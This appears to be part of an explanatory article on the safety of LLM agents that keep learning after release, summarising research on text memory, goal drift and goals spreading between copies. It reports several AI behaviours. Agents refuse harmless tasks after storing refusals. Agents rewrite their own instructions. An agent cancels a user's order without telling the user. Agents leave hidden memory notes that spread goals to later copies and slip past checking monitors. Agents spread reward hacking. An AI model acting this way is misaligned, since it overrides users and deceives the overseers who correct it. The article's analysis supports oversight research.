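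Achieving these benefits would still take work. Users' reactions don't teach an agent what a new privacy law requires, so someone has to turn the law into rewards, examples or instructions. Agents can also apply examples too broadly. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents that had stored refusals began to refuse harmless tasks as well. And a method that works well for teaching an agent new skills may not work well for improving its behaviour.

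### What developers give up

If an agent keeps learning after its safety training, its work for users becomes the latest stage of its training, and nobody has chosen that work with safety in mind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that CodeBot's weights in month six are not the ones that the testers examined.

Before release, a developer can remove a training exercise that rewards lying, but some of the agent's ordinary work after release may reward it too. For example, an agent that learns from its sales figures may find that pressuring customers increases sales. Its developer might not notice, because the customers' complaints go to a different department.

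Developers also lose some control over what the agent knows. They can leave dangerous material, such as details of weapons, out of the original training text, but a learning agent might pick it up later. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look harmless. One respondent in the survey thought search tools already make this filtering less important, while two others thought filtering would still shape a model's early concepts and tendencies. Everyone who answered the question expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to retrain models for harmful purposes.

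### Learning that people can read and limit

The survey is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays on the forum LessWrong. According to the series, the danger depends heavily on how an agent learns. An update is readable if people can see what the agent has learned, as with a note in plain English, and opaque if it consists of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. An update is bounded if something limits how far the agent can move from the released version. Enough unbounded updates could turn the agent into something completely different. Readability and boundedness are both matters of degree, as these examples show.

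| | More bounded | Less bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A short file of notes about one user | Notes, tools and standing instructions that the agent can rewrite freely |
| Opaque | A small set of extra weights with a limited effect | Retraining all the weights on each day's work |

The series favours agents that store their memories as text, which people can edit. The agent must then save each memory in a visible step, and a filter can check what it saved as well as what it read. The choice may also be hard to reverse, because once developers have built tools around text files, opaque memory would have to be much better to justify switching.

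But people can read a note without being able to predict its effect. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, text lessons from harmless tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful ones, and a reviewer would have had little reason to delete most of those lessons. There may also be too many notes to review. If an agent saves 20 a day, it has 7,300 after a year, and 10,000 such agents have 73 million. The program that retrieves notes may be opaque too, so a reviewer who reads every note still might not know why the agent saw one and not another.

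Text memory can also change an agent more than it might appear. Frozen weights limit what an agent can become, but some OpenClaw agents extensively rewrote their core instructions within 48 hours. Text memory still seems a better default than weight updates, because an operator can delete a bad note or give the released version an empty memory. Text updates still need testing, even though they are in plain English.

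### Can notes replace new weights?

The preference for text is only useful if agents can learn enough that way. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that they can't when the learning is open-ended. His examples are the game-playing program AlphaZero, which went from random moves to expert play, and a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35. No set of notes could replace those 20 years of learning, because the 15-year-old wouldn't understand the notes.

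Byrnes imagines a language model whose training text contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and which is then given a textbook on the subject without any change to its weights. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that build on the book. The model has a fixed number of layers to pass through for each token it writes, and the ideas in the book build on one another. If understanding an advanced idea takes more steps than there are layers, the model can't reach it before it has to write the next token. Byrnes thinks the model's own notes wouldn't help, because it would have to make sense of them from scratch on every pass.

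A commenter objected that writing removes this limit on the number of steps. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 100,000 layers in sequence. It could write itself a good explanation of matrices, which later passes could take in with their early layers, leaving the other layers for harder ideas. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this but thought training could improve it. However, each token carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens holds at most about 17 bits, whereas a large network's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers at every layer.

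Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it. He also cited mathematicians' apparent agreement that language models had not produced useful new ways of thinking. That evidence is now weaker, because language models have since helped to solve long-standing open problems. Their record in mathematics is therefore a poor argument that they face a firm limit, though it doesn't refute Byrnes, because a proof can combine existing concepts.

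*When Memories Get Good* argues that memory and text in the prompt can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. One forecast in *Perspectives on continual learning* gives the example of the commentator Dean Ball, who found that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his old projects, find a dataset problem he had run into months before, and allow for it in a new plan. Ball sees this as a kind of on-the-job learning, and it needs no weight updates.

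Both views may be right, but about different kinds of work. A personal assistant mostly needs facts and routines that its user could write down. An agent that spends years developing a new field of science might need new weights, so the pressure to allow opaque, unbounded learning may be strongest for the most capable research agents. According to the survey article, Byrnes doesn't welcome this, because he thinks an agent that learns this way couldn't reliably ensure that even its own future self would keep its present aims.

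### Could an agent revise its own goals?

Agents can already drift because of what they experience and what users reward. The LessWrong series suggests that more capable agents might also change by thinking about their goals and saving their conclusions.

Suppose a personal agent has learned both to respect its user's choices and to protect the user's health. The user orders cigarettes, so the two values conflict. The agent decides that both values were about the user's long-term wellbeing, and it saves this as a principle. A month later, it cancels the order without telling the user. Replacing several values with one simpler principle is called value systematisation. People have used similar reasoning to extend moral concern to animals, so it isn't always bad, but its results are hard to predict.

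The evidence for each step varies a lot.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent reflects on how to reach its goals | Models already do this when they plan |
| It questions the goals themselves | Mostly arguments and expert opinion |
| It replaces several values with a simpler one | Mostly an analogy with human moral thinking |
| It saves the conclusion, which changes later behaviour | Experiments show that stored text can change behaviour |

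Eight of nine survey respondents expected agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in the first agents able to do most paid work. The survey was small, and its organisers call it fairly low-effort, so these numbers are mainly evidence that researchers disagree. Reflection might not cause significant drift if an agent reflects only on its methods, or if its safety training is good enough for its goals to survive reflection. One respondent thought goal reflection was most likely when an agent's tendencies conflict or its goals don't determine what it should do in an unfamiliar situation.

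*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), which studied models that repeatedly modified themselves, offers some reassuring evidence. All the models stated three values in common, although they went through very different numbers of rounds of modification. GPT-4o kept using the same words for its values through more than 100 rounds. But the paper warns that stable statements don't guarantee stable behaviour. The Claude models, for example, treated safety as a practical limit on what they did and not as one of their values, so someone who looked only at their listed values would have missed it.

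### Could goals spread between copies?

A goal that arises in one agent could spread to others through a shared memory. Mallen argues in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that long-term goals are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to influence later agents that could continue its work. An agent that only wants to finish today's task has little reason to do this. In Mallen's example, an AI that dislikes how its company treats AIs occasionally leaves notes about this in a memory that people can't read. Later copies read the notes, and the concern gradually becomes common among them.

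Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Since then, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) has shown in 20 test scenarios that a harmful goal can pass from one agent to a later one. The later agent adopted the goal and acted on it in 71% of runs, which fell to 34% when another language model checked the memories. The rate was still 11% when the agents had no memory tool, because they left the goal in ordinary files. But the researchers had put the goal in the first agent's instructions, and nothing spread when they left it out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that goals can spread, but not that agents will develop dangerous ones by themselves.

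How far a goal spreads depends on how many agents read the same memory. Suppose, for illustration, that every handover has a 71% chance of passing on the goal. If each agent has only one successor, the chance that the goal lasts through five handovers is 0.71<sup>5</sup> ≈ 18%. If ten agents read each agent's notes, the goal reaches about seven of them, and each of those can pass it on. Even with a 34% chance, it would reach more than three of the ten on average and keep spreading. Private memories are therefore safer than shared ones, even when both are text.

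Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research sees this as a trait that spread through the internet after release. The case suggests that copies of a model can influence one another without a shared memory, but repeating a nickname is very different from having a long-term plan.

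Redwood Research considered the spread of serious misalignment quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were bad at long-term planning, stealth and working reliably. It expects the risk to grow as models improve, and some of the models it discussed already have successors. Of the five companies whose reports it reviewed, only Anthropic had explicitly discussed the risk for a particular model.

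A commenter on Mallen's article made a good case for expecting agents' notes to spread sloppy work and reward hacking rather than power-seeking. Notes that help with the current task get quick results, so agents may keep and copy them more often than notes that serve a distant goal. With frozen weights, it may also be very hard to write a note that makes a well-trained model pursue power. Mallen replied that deployed agents return to the same projects, so they have more reason to think about their future influence than a model in a short training exercise. The commenter agreed but still thought text memories were unlikely to lead agents to plan for power.

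An operator can reduce the risk by keeping memories separate and having a fresh copy of the released version check them for signs of a spreading goal. Mallen warns that a copy that finds the goal persuasive might not report it, so operators should also watch for notes that agents refer to unusually often. This already matters for Meta's personal agent, Muse. If its shared lessons don't pass directly between users' machines, as Meta says, the company can at least test each one before millions of agents learn it.
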